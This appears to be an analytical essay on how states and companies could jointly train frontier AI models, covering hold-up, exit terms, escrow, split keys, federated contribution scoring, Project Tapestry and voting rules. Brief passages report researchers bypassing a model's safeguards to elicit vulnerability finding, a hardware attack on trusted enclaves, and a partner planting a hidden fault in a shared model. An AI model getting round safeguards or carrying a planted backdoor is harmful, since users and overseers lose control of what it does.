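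Work shares followed the states' participation, much as ESA's contracts do. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, complained at the 2025 Paris Air Show that this entitled the German and Spanish units of Airbus to two-thirds of the work on an aircraft his company was supposed to lead, according to SLDinfo's *The Paris Air Show 2025 and Tales of FCAS*. SLDinfo's *An Update on FCAS* (2025) reported that Dassault later demanded clear authority as prime contractor, protection for its intellectual property, and 51% of the work instead of a third. A German publication put the demand at 80%, which Trappier denied, according to Air Data News' *Dassault calls for clear leadership in FCAS fighter program*.

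Dassault could push this hard because it had a good outside option. Trappier told French parliamentarians in April 2025 that the company largely had the skills to build the aircraft alone, according to DGAP's *How FCAS Can Move Forward*. German industry did not have those skills, as Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, later acknowledged.

The leaders of Germany and France gave up on their €100 billion joint fighter jet project in June 2026 (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). A better contract might not have saved it, because bargaining over control was only part of the trouble. France needed an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier, and Germany needed neither capability. Pistorius blamed the companies, but he also told a parliamentary hearing in November that the project had begun with too much "ideological superstructure"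 and too little attention to organisation and contracts. Governments were at least partly responsible for those early problems.

France is leaving with much of what it learned. Its air force chief says the work on stealth, drones and communications won't be lost, and France now plans its own fighter for 2040, according to UA.News' *France to independently develop Rafale successor after FCAS closure*. France and Germany still intend to build the combat cloud together. Germany expects to decide by the end of March 2027 whether to join the British, Italian and Japanese fighter programme or back a new one led by Airbus, according to AviationPros' *Germany’s Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026). Joining the existing programme would need the consent of its three partners, which have spent years negotiating their terms.

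### The data centre and the country around it

A state that hosts a shared data centre has more control over it than a factory owner has over a factory, because the state decides on permits, electricity and visas for foreign engineers, and its police can close the building. The host's bargaining position is strongest after the other partners have paid and loaded their data but before the run finishes. After the run, the host still controls access to the machine, which matters a lot to any partner that uses the model as a hosted service.

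When Britain left the EU, it lost automatic access to the encrypted signal of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. This signal, the Public Regulated Service, is for armed forces, police and other authorised users, while any phone can use Galileo's open signal. Britain had put in about £1.2 billion, and a company in Surrey built the navigation payloads for many of the satellites. But under EU rules from 2011, which Britain helped to make, a country outside the EU needs a special agreement to use the encrypted signal.

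After the Brexit vote, the EU was willing to discuss British access to the secure signal but not a continued British role in the most sensitive design work. Britain wanted both, and talked of reclaiming its money. In late 2018 Theresa May's government abandoned the secure service and said Britain would build its own satellites, at an estimated cost of up to £5 billion. Ministers cancelled that plan in 2020, and British phones still use the open signal.

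Britain had accepted the exit terms when it expected to stay. A small state joining an AI consortium could easily do the same. If its officials could use the model only through the host's servers, leaving would put it in Britain's position. It would be much better off with its own copy of the weights.

### Chips, cloud services and a government outside the consortium

A consortium can also depend on a government that is not a member. In June 2026, a US government order cut foreign users off from Anthropic's models with almost no warning. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts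 Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had a strong incentive to play down the problem, and the government's letter gave no details that could be used to check its claim. Who was right hardly mattered for foreign users, who had no part in the talks. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) argues that Washington hadn't seriously considered the effect on them.

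American users regained access first, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on 26 June, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international Mythos partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

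Those commitments include early access for government testers, a large allocation of compute for government work and prompt reports of misuse. This looks a lot like hold-up, since Anthropic had already paid to train and launch the models when it agreed. But it had been working with the government on these matters for ten weeks, and some of the commitments cover things it did before the order, so it's hard to tell how much the order added.

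The June order applied to a hosted service, so it would not have affected a consortium that ran its own weights on its own machines. Such a consortium would still need replacement chips and updates to the software that runs them, and American companies supply most of both. It would be more exposed to American orders if it rented an American cloud or had an American chip company as partner E. An order worded like the one in June could bar most of the partners' researchers from their own model, because nearly all of those researchers would be foreign nationals.

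Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend that middle powers look for leverage at chokepoints in the AI supply chain. The Netherlands has obvious leverage through ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Leicht doubts that economic interdependence restrains the current US administration. The June episode somewhat supports his view, since the order hit countries that supply parts of the American AI industry along with everyone else. But it lasted less than three weeks, so those countries had little time to use any leverage they had.

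### Once the model exists

Before training, F's prepared data are worth little without A's cluster, so F's main danger is hold-up. After training, most of the value is in the file of model weights. If F has a copy, it no longer needs A's permission to use the model. But F's data have already shaped the weights, so A can keep benefiting from them without paying F anything more. The danger then is that a partner leaves with the weights. It could use or sell the current model while it stops paying for upkeep, safety tests and the next model.

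During training, engineers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the weights so far, in case the machines fail. A late checkpoint may be almost as good as the finished model, so a partner with access to the storage could take one and leave the consortium before training ends, without making its last payment.

Copying also changes Grossman and Hart's trade-off, because all seven partners can have the weights at once, whereas F can gain control of the cluster only if A gives it up. Giving every partner a copy suits governments better than competing companies. Partners that use the weights for separate purposes, such as their own public services, each get a better fallback with little loss to the others. But if they sell to the same customers, each extra copy reduces what the others can earn, and E may then keep its best engineers away from the project.

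### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI have spent years arguing over who may use OpenAI's frontier models. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and supplied most of its computing. In return, it got rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure cloud became the only one through which other companies could build on the models. The contract tied these rights to the achievement of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI has described as AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as a person. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare this early.

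Microsoft and OpenAI could each hurt the other. Microsoft had built data centres around OpenAI's models and could lose its rights to the models. OpenAI needed huge amounts of computing and for years could buy it only from Microsoft. From January 2025, OpenAI could use other suppliers for new capacity, but only if Microsoft declined to provide it.

According to OpenAI (2025), the October 2025 revision of its agreement with Microsoft required an independent expert panel to verify any AGI declaration. Microsoft could use the models and products through 2032, even after AGI, but its access to confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. Azure's exclusivity and OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft still lasted until AGI. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

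This version lasted six months. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI alongside a cloud deal, and that Microsoft hinted it might dispute the cloud deal but never went to court. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft both announced the same new terms (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell on any cloud. It pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of how its technology progresses.

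The companies' terms thus now depend on dates and a sum that an accountant can check, rather than on an event that nobody can define. A consortium could copy this by letting partners use the weights from a fixed date, rather than from the day the model is "safe" or "complete". The drawback is that a date can prove badly wrong. If OpenAI builds something like AGI in 2028, Microsoft will keep its licence for several more years on terms agreed before anyone knew what the licence was worth. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI after the October deal, so it got back part of whatever it conceded, a protection that a group of states would lack.

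### Making it expensive to leave

The simplest protection against a sudden departure is a notice period, which gives the other partners time to replace the leaver's money or machines. However, a partner that gives a year's notice can spend that year copying everything it has access to. The consortium could suspend the leaver's access to new weights as soon as it gives notice, but then a partner planning to leave would hide this for as long as it could.

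ITER, the fusion project, adds exit payments. Its founding agreement bars withdrawal for the first ten years, and a partner that leaves still owes its share of construction. The host, the EU, has no right to withdraw at all, which makes sense because the reactor is on its territory. The same rule would be a good one to apply to partner A. Leicht proposes something similar for AI. Member states would irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure, and a state that left early would lose its ownership stake. He worries that Washington would otherwise persuade members to leave one at a time by offering them data centres and exemptions from chip controls.

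Exit payments make joining less attractive, however. Take the earlier project in which each partner pays 10 for a model worth 15, and suppose that D's departure would cost the others 12. Charging D exactly 12 would make it leave only when its gain exceeds their loss. But D's next government might pull out for reasons that have nothing to do with the project. If D puts the chance of that at $p$ and would keep its copy, it joins only if

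$$5 - 12p > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \tfrac{5}{12} \approx 42\%.$$

At an exit fee of 30, D would join only if it thought its chance of leaving was below about 17%. A consortium that sets a very high exit fee may attract only members that were unlikely to leave anyway.

### Copies, spare machines and escrow

A right to leave with a copy protects small partners from a domineering host. If F could get 12 from its share of the work with its own copy, it would expect 14 under the earlier formula and would invest. Project Tapestry, the federated training project, promises that partners can keep their own versions of the shared model. The right doesn't help F if A refuses to start the run, because there would be nothing to copy. It also means that partners lose little by leaving. And if testers later find that the model can help someone build a weapon, the consortium can't recall the copies.

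Spreading the hardware over several states gives each host less control, but only if the consortium buys spare capacity. Suppose each host has a 10% chance of blocking its site in a given year, independently of the others. With one site, the project faces a 10% risk. If it splits the same hardware over three sites and needs all of them, the risk rises to

$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%,$$

and three governments now have a veto instead of one. If each site has half the required capacity, any two are enough, and the risk falls to about 3%. The consortium then has to buy 50% more hardware. Leicht guesses that a serious attempt at the frontier would need $275 billion to $300 billion of computing, so the spare half would cost around $140 billion to $150 billion. He admits that his numbers could be off by a lot.

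Training across distant sites is also slower, because the machines have to exchange updates over long connections. Three sites full of American chips all depend on the same export rules, so they can't be treated as independent for the kind of risk that became obvious in June.

Escrow is a cheaper option. Software customers have long asked suppliers to deposit source code with a neutral agent, which releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. A consortium could deposit weights, training code and records of the data in the same way. If A blocked the run, the others would get the latest checkpoint and continue training elsewhere.

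The escrow agent must be able to check whether the release conditions have been met. "No training for 30 days" works much better than "A has acted in bad faith", although a 30-day rule would also release everything after a long power failure. Somebody also has to test the deposits, because it may be very hard to continue training from a checkpoint without working training code. The agent becomes a valuable target for thieves, and the government of the country where it keeps its vault could seize it. Escrow doesn't provide a second cluster, so it helps only partners that can find other machines. Even a clear breach may be hard to pursue in court if a state claims immunity.

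### Splitting the keys to the weights

The partners could instead encrypt the weights and divide the key, so that no single partner can decrypt them. *How to Share a Secret* (Adi Shamir, 1979) gives the standard method. If the key is 42 and any two of three partners should be able to recover it, the system can use the line $y = 42 + 5x$ and give the partners its heights at $x = 1$, $2$ and $3$, which are 47, 52 and 57. Any two of these points determine the line, and its height at $x = 0$ is the key. One point is consistent with every possible key, so it reveals nothing about the key, provided that the system picks the slope at random and does its arithmetic in a suitable number system. To require five partners out of seven, the system uses a curve that takes five points to determine.

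If all seven partners must agree to open the encrypted weights file, none can leave with a usable copy, but any one of them can hold up the rest, which is the multiple veto that Hart and Moore warned against. With a threshold of five, it takes three partners to block use, and any five can act without the other two. The partners can also lose two shares and still open the file, whereas with a threshold of seven, one lost share could make the weights permanently unreadable.

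A split key protects weights in storage, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Whoever operates that computer could then copy them, and if the partners reassemble the key on an ordinary machine, its operator could copy the key too. Some processors can keep data encrypted in memory and release it only to approved software. But in October 2025 researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to get past such protections on Intel and AMD processors, with equipment costing less than $1,000. They showed that the same weakness could also undermine Nvidia's version. The attack needs physical access to the server, which a data centre's host always has.

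Split keys also conflict with the reason many states would join, which is to have a model that nobody else can switch off. A state that wants the model for its intelligence service won't ask four other governments for permission each time it starts a server. Split keys are probably most useful between the end of training and release, while the testing institute (G) examines the model and the partners decide whether anyone should have a copy.

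## Checking what each partner contributes to a shared model

Split keys and escrow protect a model that already exists. During training, somebody has to judge whether each partner's work is improving the model. This is hard even when the partners all work in one building, and much harder when each trains on its own machines with data that nobody else may see.

### One round of training across sites

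Federated learning trains one model on data that stay in many places. *Consortium Training* (Wampler, 2026) gives the example of face recognition on phones, where each phone receives a model, trains it on its owner's face and sends back only the changes, so the pictures never leave the phone. Project Tapestry, the AI Alliance's federated project, plans to do this with dozens of large institutions and calls it consortium training. According to a Project Tapestry reference document (2026), each site trains alone for hundreds or thousands of steps before it sends back its changes.

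In each round, a coordinator sends every partner the current base model. Each partner trains it on local data and returns a model update, which is the difference between its new weights and the old ones. Reviewers test the updates, and the coordinator combines those that pass and sends out the new base. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \sum_i w_i \Delta_i,$$

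where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\Delta_i$ is partner $i$'s update and the shares $w_i$ add up to 1. Suppose one number in the model is 0.50, and three equally weighted partners change it by +0.04, +0.02 and −0.03. The average change is +0.01, so the number becomes 0.51. The coordinator does the same for every other number in the model.

Joint training is possible over ordinary long-distance links because partners send updates rarely. An update to a model with 400 billion parameters is 800 gigabytes and takes roughly eleven minutes to send on a 10-gigabit line, which is manageable once every thousand training steps but not at every step. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023 and that Tapestry builds on, matched ordinary training with eight groups of processors while communicating 500 times less. But with infrequent updates, the coordinator also learns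 less about how each partner is working, because it receives only one very large file of numbers after a long gap.

A partner that also runs the central site could keep the best checkpoint for itself and send the others an older one as the base. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the file would prove that everyone got the same base, but not that it was the best one available.

Local training gives partners the most opportunity to cheat. F, the university network in the seven-partner consortium, might train on web pages the base model has already seen, or on a copy of B's data, and claim the data is a national archive. It might run a tenth of the training steps it promised. It might also assign whichever engineers its own projects can spare, which is particularly hard to prove because good engineers sometimes get bad results too.

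F can also hold back improvements. It could train one version on its ordinary records and another on its best ones, then return the first version's update and keep the better model for itself. Tapestry lets partners reserve sensitive data for their own versions, so an outsider can't easily tell whether F withheld the data to protect patients or to keep its lead.

Some updates harm the shared model, and a good average score doesn't rule this out. Poor data can damage the model's skill in another partner's language, and a malicious partner could try to plant a fault that appears only in situations the reviewers don't test. The reviewers may also be biased, since most of them will work for partners that want their own data to score well.

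### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Write $v(S)$ for the gain on some benchmark when only the partners in group $S$ train the model, and $N$ for the full set of $n$ partners. The leave-one-out value of partner $i$ is what the full group would lose without it:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, imagines the partners joining one at a time. It averages what partner $i$ adds on arrival over every possible order:

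$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are there when $i$ arrives.

If A, B and C are the only partners, A alone would raise the benchmark score by 6 points, B by 6 and C by 4. A and B together would raise it by 7, A and C by 10, B and C by 10, and all three by 11. The leave-one-out values are 11 − 10 = 1 for both A and B, and 11 − 7 = 4 for C.

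For the Shapley value, A arrives first with probability 1/3 and adds 6. It arrives after B alone with probability 1/6 and adds 1, after C alone with probability 1/6 and adds 6, and last with probability 1/3 and adds 1. So

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(6) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1) + \tfrac{1}{6}(6) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = 3.5.$$

B also gets 3.5, because its position is the same as A's. C adds 4 whenever it arrives, so it gets 4.

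A and B evidently have much the same data. Leave-one-out credits a partner only for what nobody else supplies, so it is a good guide to whose departure would hurt the group. It gives A and B almost no credit, even though the group would lose 7 points if both left. The Shapley value accounts for the group's need for one of the two and splits the credit between them.

Shapley values always add up to the group's total gain, 11 here, so the partners can use them to divide a budget. Leave-one-out values add up to only 6 here, and in other cases they add up to more than the total gain. For example, if two partners produce a gain of 10 together but none separately, each scores 10, for a sum of 20.

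If seven partners in Holmstrom's model of team effort could measure what every subgroup would produce, either method would credit each partner with exactly its own effort, and each would then supply the efficient amount. But real contributions overlap, and partners can arrange the overlaps to their own advantage.

### Gaming the scores with duplicate data

Before B joins, A and C have Shapley values of 6 and 4. Adding B raises the total by only 1, yet B gets 3.5 and A drops from 6 to 3.5. If the consortium pays partners by Shapley value, A has good reason to vote against admitting B, and B has good reason to bring data much like A's.

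A can also increase its total value by registering its research agency as a separate partner with the same data. The model is no better, but A and its agency now get about 4.33 between them, up from 3.5, because A in effect appears twice in the list of possible arrivals. B's value falls from 3.5 to about 2.67.

Leave-one-out defeats that trick, since dropping either A or its agency changes nothing and both score zero. But it lets one partner sabotage another. If B adds a copy of C's data to its own, C's score falls from 4 to 0 because the group no longer needs C, while B's score stays at 1. If the partners divide a fixed budget in proportion to these scores, B's share rises from a sixth to a half. The same copying works under Shapley, where B's score would rise from 3.5 to 5.5 and C's would fall from 4 to 2.

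The partners could compare fingerprints of their files without exchanging the files. That would catch exact copies but probably miss translated or reworded ones. According to the AI Alliance, Tapestry asks contributors to describe where their data came from, who owns it and what the licence allows. These descriptions are useful when contributors are honest, but a dishonest contributor could give false answers. An independent examiner, such as the testing institute G, could inspect random samples at each site under a secrecy agreement.

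### Estimating the values at a bearable cost

Seven partners can form $2^7 = 128$ groups. The empty group needs no training, and the partners will train the full consortium's model anyway, so an exact Shapley calculation could take up to 126 extra training runs. At $100 million each, those would cost $12.6 billion. Leave-one-out needs only seven extra runs, but they would still raise the total training cost from $100 million to $800 million.

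Most practical methods avoid retraining. The coordinator saves the updates partners send, combines only those from a subset, such as A and C, and tests the resulting model. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) calls the version that repeats this in every round the multi-round Shapley value. Testing 128 combinations of saved updates takes far less computation than training 128 models. However, the result differs slightly from the original definition, because each round starts from a model that already includes everyone's earlier updates. If the model learned chemistry from A's data in the first month, A may appear to contribute nothing in the second.

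Sampling cuts the number of tests further:

- *Federated Learning within Global Energy Budget over Heterogeneous Edge Accelerators* (2025) tests at most three groups per participant and fits the values to those results. For seven partners, that means 21 groups instead of 128.
- *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025) applies Owen sampling, which draws random groups at many different typical sizes and averages what a partner adds to them.
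- *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) describes methods whose number of tests grows roughly as $n \log^2 n$, instead of doubling with each new partner.

These savings matter far more for hundreds of phones than for seven governments, because a consortium of seven could test all 128 combinations of saved updates and avoid sampling error.

That error can be large. In the three-partner example, one random order of arrival gives A either 6 or 1, when the right answer is 3.5. Averaging 25 random orders leaves a typical error of 0.5, and averaging 100 leaves 0.25. Choosing the orders more carefully helps a lot. In this example, averaging any order with its reverse gives exactly the right answer, though it wouldn't in every case. At frontier scale, nobody can easily measure how accurate an estimate is, because that would require the expensive calculation the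 estimate is meant to replace.

Estimates that take little compute still depend on a test set, and whoever chooses it can decide which partners seem to contribute most. The coordinator normally holds the test data. If those data are mostly in English, Polish medical records will seem to contribute almost nothing, even if they help Polish hospitals a great deal. Partners should probably agree on the tests before training, keep the actual questions secret and score each language separately.

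Privacy protections also make checking harder. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates, so the coordinator can't remove partner A's update and test the model without it. Partner A can run this test itself by subtracting its update from the sum, and then report the score, but *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* points out that a selfish participant can lie about the result. A consortium therefore has to choose how much of each partner's update its reviewers may see. A partner with hospital records will want them to see less than a partner worried about free riders will.

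### Free riding and contracts in experiments

Free riding in federated learning can take almost no effort. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2021) studies participants that return the shared model without training it and still receive the finished version. Comparing the returned model with the one sent out catches this, so the paper also studies free riders that disguise their updates as real work. It proves that under certain conditions the final model still converges to the one the honest participants would have built, which means they might not notice the free riding.

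In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) showed that giving everyone the same model can cause so much free riding that the benefits of sharing disappear. Their remedy, which requires no payments, is to give each participant a model whose accuracy depends on how much data that participant supplied. This could suit companies that buy access to a hosted service. It fits badly with a consortium that has promised every member the full weights, and it fails if the consortium publishes them.

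*Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* (2026) tests a contract meant to keep participation worthwhile for each partner throughout training. After a grace period, no participant's running surplus may fall more than a fixed allowance below zero. In one experiment, participants broke even or gained in 98.9% and 97.2% of the cases counted in two settings, but in only 2.8% in a harder third setting. Each case is one participant in one round. The contract works only where the shared output layer, the part of the model that turns its calculations into answers, serves the participants well enough.

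Splitting the output layer raised the rate of worthwhile participation from 2.8% to 87.7% in one experiment and from 17.9% to 42.7% in a second. The gains may be smaller than they look, because the figures for the split version use a different definition of worthwhile participation. Still, the collapse in the third setting suggests that well-designed terms can do little for a partner if the shared model performs poorly on its data.

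*Carpe Diem* (2025) ties incentives to critical learning periods, phases of training in which poor contributions can do lasting damage to the model. A contract that pays the same for every round gives a partner no special reason to send its best data during these periods.

Almost all of this research uses tiny models. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026), for example, illustrates the Shapley value with three participants and a model that recognises handwritten digits. In their founding 2017 paper on federated learning, McMahan and colleagues used a network with about 1.7 million parameters for that task. A 400-billion-parameter model is about 240,000 times larger. The Shapley arithmetic is the same at any size, but a larger model costs more to test and has more skills in which a fault could go unnoticed.

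Training over the internet is much closer to the frontier than research on incentives is. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* describes a run with a 72-billion-parameter model. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports an early run with 100 billion parameters at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. Both are developers' own claims, and the second describes only an early run, not a finished model. But they show that long distances between machines no longer limit training to toy models.

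In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model with anonymous participants who earned cryptocurrency for their work. Their system measured the model's error before and after adding each participant's update, and checked that participants weren't all submitting the same work. The participants supplied processors, and the training data were public. But when a partner trains on private archives, nobody else can repeat even a small part of its work to check that the update is genuine.

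### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition with more than 200 member organisations, launched Tapestry on 8 April 2026. It planned a board of representatives from "major contributing organizations" (AI Alliance, 2026). About 30 researchers and institutional partners met in Paris on 7 and 8 May to plan the architecture. The project's "N+1" design has one shared base and a separate version for each of the N partners to own and adapt.

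According to the AI Alliance, Christopher Nguyễn of the company Aitomatic told the workshop that the design should prevent capture. "You can't participate and then have things yanked from you" when somebody else changes strategy, he said. He wanted the architecture to guarantee this so that partners wouldn't have to rely on contracts alone. A partner that fell out with the others would still have its data, machines and a working model.

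Dean Wampler of IBM and the AI Alliance proposed borrowing rules from open-source software. Maintainers would review each update before merging it, and the project would keep a record of every version and be able to reverse a single partner's update. Reversal works well if someone spots a bad update soon. Otherwise, the other partners will have trained on top of it, and subtracting it won't remove its effect on their work. The safe remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint and train again, which could waste months of everyone's computing. At the same workshop, Hector Liu of MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, argued for records that trace each checkpoint back to its training data, which would at least show how far back to go.

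Project Tapestry's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC* describes a small prototype that shows how the review might work. The prototype rejects updates below a quality floor and caps the influence of any one participant. The cap protects the smaller partners but weakens the largest partner's incentive to contribute. If A could supply 60% of the useful training and the cap is 25%, much of A's extra effort will improve A's own version and hardly affect the shared base. A might stop at the cap, or enter through two agencies to get two caps. According to Project Tapestry's *Base Model Training Work Group*, the project's technical group has yet to decide how to weight contributions without letting anyone use the weighting to take control of the project, how often partners should send updates, and who makes that choice.

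In June, BharatGen, India's government-backed model developer, agreed to anchor the country's part in Tapestry. The project completed its first milestone on 1 September 2026, with two proofs of concept across four sites. BharatGen and Australia's Monash University trained together in one of the proofs of concept. The other two sites were in Sydney and Virginia.

According to the AI Alliance's summary, the results were mixed. With total training held constant, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. This is a drawback for a project that plans to communicate rarely, although DiLoCo's success suggests that better merging methods could help. Each site kept training when a peer lost its connection, using the latest update the site had received.

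The Indian site had more processors and a faster network than the Australian site, Monash. It finished processing its data early and merged only a couple of Monash's updates. A contribution score based on merged updates would have made Monash look as if it was shirking, when it only had slower equipment. The consortium would need to record each site's hardware and working time before accusing anyone of free riding.

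The teams also tried to adapt a model to local cultures. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026), a press release from October, says only that the teams "demonstrated cultural alignment". The project's results page reports that extra training changed the model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. If contributions are scored on a survey-style benchmark, a partner could therefore raise its score without making the model any better for its citizens.

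The results summary omits the models' sizes and the scores behind the "third worse" figure, so it is weak evidence about training at the frontier. Mint's *India must build foundational AI models or risk becoming a mere consumer* reports that BharatGen has separately built a 17-billion-parameter model with access to 1,400 GPUs. That gives some idea of what the strongest partner can do alone. Tapestry's roadmap calls for a small model trained from scratch by the end of 2026 and a frontier-scale effort from summer 2027 at the earliest, if the project has enough compute, data and money by then.

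The project's published plans don't say who will provide the compute for a frontier run or who will pay for it. According to the AI Alliance, a provisional working group on certification is to define what evidence partners must produce before the project accepts claims about a model's capability, safety or cultural fit. Another group is turning a first draft of the data rules into a framework that partners can sign. The project promises contributors "contribution accounting" but has not published a formula. If board seats go to major contributors, the formula will affect who governs the project as well as who gets credit, so partners may fight hard over it.

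### Races to learn from one another

Partners also take home know-how, such as how to filter data or rescue a failing training run, and nobody can subtract that from a departing partner's copy of the weights. Hamel (1991), in *Competition for Competence and Inter-partner Learning Within International Strategic Alliances*, examined nine international alliances and found that some partners learned much faster than others. A partner's speed depended on whether it had joined in order to learn, how open the other company was, and how well its staff could absorb new skills. Fast learners then needed their partners less and gained bargaining power over them.

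*The Dynamics of Learning Alliances* (Khanna, Gulati and Nohria, 1998) explained when this turns into a race. It distinguished common benefits, which partners get from working together, from private benefits, which one partner gets by applying what it learned to its business outside the alliance. A company with many outside businesses can use new skills in more places, so it has more to gain privately.

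Suppose membership costs a partner 3 a year and brings common benefits of 2 a year. The partner loses 1 a year by staying, which is worthwhile only while it is still learning something valuable. If E, the chip company, can learn what it wants in one year and F needs two, E will leave after the first year, when F is only halfway through. F can foresee this, so it will hurry to learn and avoid teaching. If common benefits were 4 a year, both would stay after they had finished learning, so neither would need to hurry.

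Partners who want to learn from the others also have a reason to send good staff, because weak engineers are poor at picking up other people's methods. A partner might send excellent engineers and tell them to listen more than they talk. Contribution scores based on model updates would not detect this, because when an engineer does share advice, its effects appear in the updates of whichever partners follow it.

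The AI Alliance's governance rules forbid members to bring confidential information into its projects, partly to comply with competition law. This limits what a company can lose by taking part, but it also keeps a partner's most valuable methods out of the shared work if they are secret. The Alliance's standard licence for the weights of models it manages, Apache 2.0, lets anyone build a private version without giving the improvements back.

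Hamel's alliances were between companies, many of them competitors, whereas several of Tapestry's partners want others to learn. Vietnam's consul general in San Francisco, Hoang Anh Tuan, said one benefit of joining was training for his country's engineers. The risk is that a partner learns enough to leave. BharatGen told Mint that it plans to build its own models with 70 billion to 100 billion parameters and eventually a trillion. If BharatGen succeeds, Tapestry will have to offer it something it can't build in India.

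## Voting, benefit sharing and the institutions proposed for joint training

A partner that could build its own model, as BharatGen hopes to, will want a real say in the shared model before it contributes much. How much say it gets depends on the consortium's voting rule.

### Three ways to vote

Unanimity gives every member a veto. A state can join without fearing that the others will outvote it, but any member can block decisions until somebody pays it to stop. If each of seven partners independently approves 90% of proposals, only 48% of proposals will pass under unanimity, compared with 97% if five votes are enough.

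*Lit review of some international organisations*, an informal research note that relies partly on conversations with language models, cites a study of about 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. The study found that small organisations and those dealing with security were more likely to require unanimity. A frontier AI consortium would probably be both small and concerned with security, so its founders may well be tempted to require unanimity too.

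Giving each member one vote and deciding by simple majority is much quicker, but it lets the majority spend the minority's money. In the seven-partner consortium, four small partners could outvote A, even though they all depend on A's supercomputer. Powerful states expected to lose votes in the UN General Assembly, so they made sure its resolutions wouldn't be binding. One vote per state works at CERN, probably because its members mostly want to do the same physics.

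Weighted voting gives more votes to members that pay more, as at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. This reassures large contributors, but a member's share of the votes can be a poor measure of its power to influence decisions.

The Banzhaf index counts how often each member's support is decisive. Suppose A, B and C are the only members, with 50%, 30% and 20% of the votes, and a proposal needs more than half to pass. It can pass with the support of A and B, A and C, or all three. B and C can't pass it without A because together they have exactly half the votes.

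A is decisive in all three groups, because none of them can win without it. B is decisive only when it votes with A alone, and so is C. That makes five decisive votes in total, so the members' power is

$$A = \tfrac{3}{5} = 60\%, \qquad B = \tfrac{1}{5} = 20\%, \qquad C = \tfrac{1}{5} = 20\%.$$

B has 50% more votes than C but no more power. If B sells A one percentage point of the votes, A has 51% and can pass anything alone, so its power rises to 100%. If the members instead raise the threshold to 75%, every proposal needs both A and B, so C's vote never matters even though C pays for a fifth of the votes.

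The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, which is wrong if B and C are close allies. But it identifies any member that can decide every vote and any that can decide none, and a state should check for both before it signs.

### Different rules for different decisions

The right voting threshold depends mostly on whether the members can reverse a mistake and on what happens while they disagree. Nobody can take back published model weights, so releasing them should require a large supermajority.

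Stopping a training run should be much easier, because the partners can restart it from a checkpoint. Any two members, or the testing institute alone, could be allowed to pause a run, and an ordinary majority could resume it. Leaving 10,000 processors idle for a week costs about $3.4 million at a rental price of $2 an hour each, which is a small expense for protection against a dangerous model. But members could also use pauses to extract concessions from their partners, so each pause should expire unless the institute reports a problem.

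ITER requires unanimity to approve its budget, appoint its director-general and admit new members, according to *Lit review*. An AI consortium would be safer approving its budget by supermajority and continuing last year's budget during a deadlock, so that one member couldn't stop staff from being paid. Each member would also want a cap on its own payments, since the others could otherwise vote to triple them. A high threshold can still give one member a veto. Changing IMF members' quotas requires 85% of votes, and only the United States has enough votes to block a change alone.

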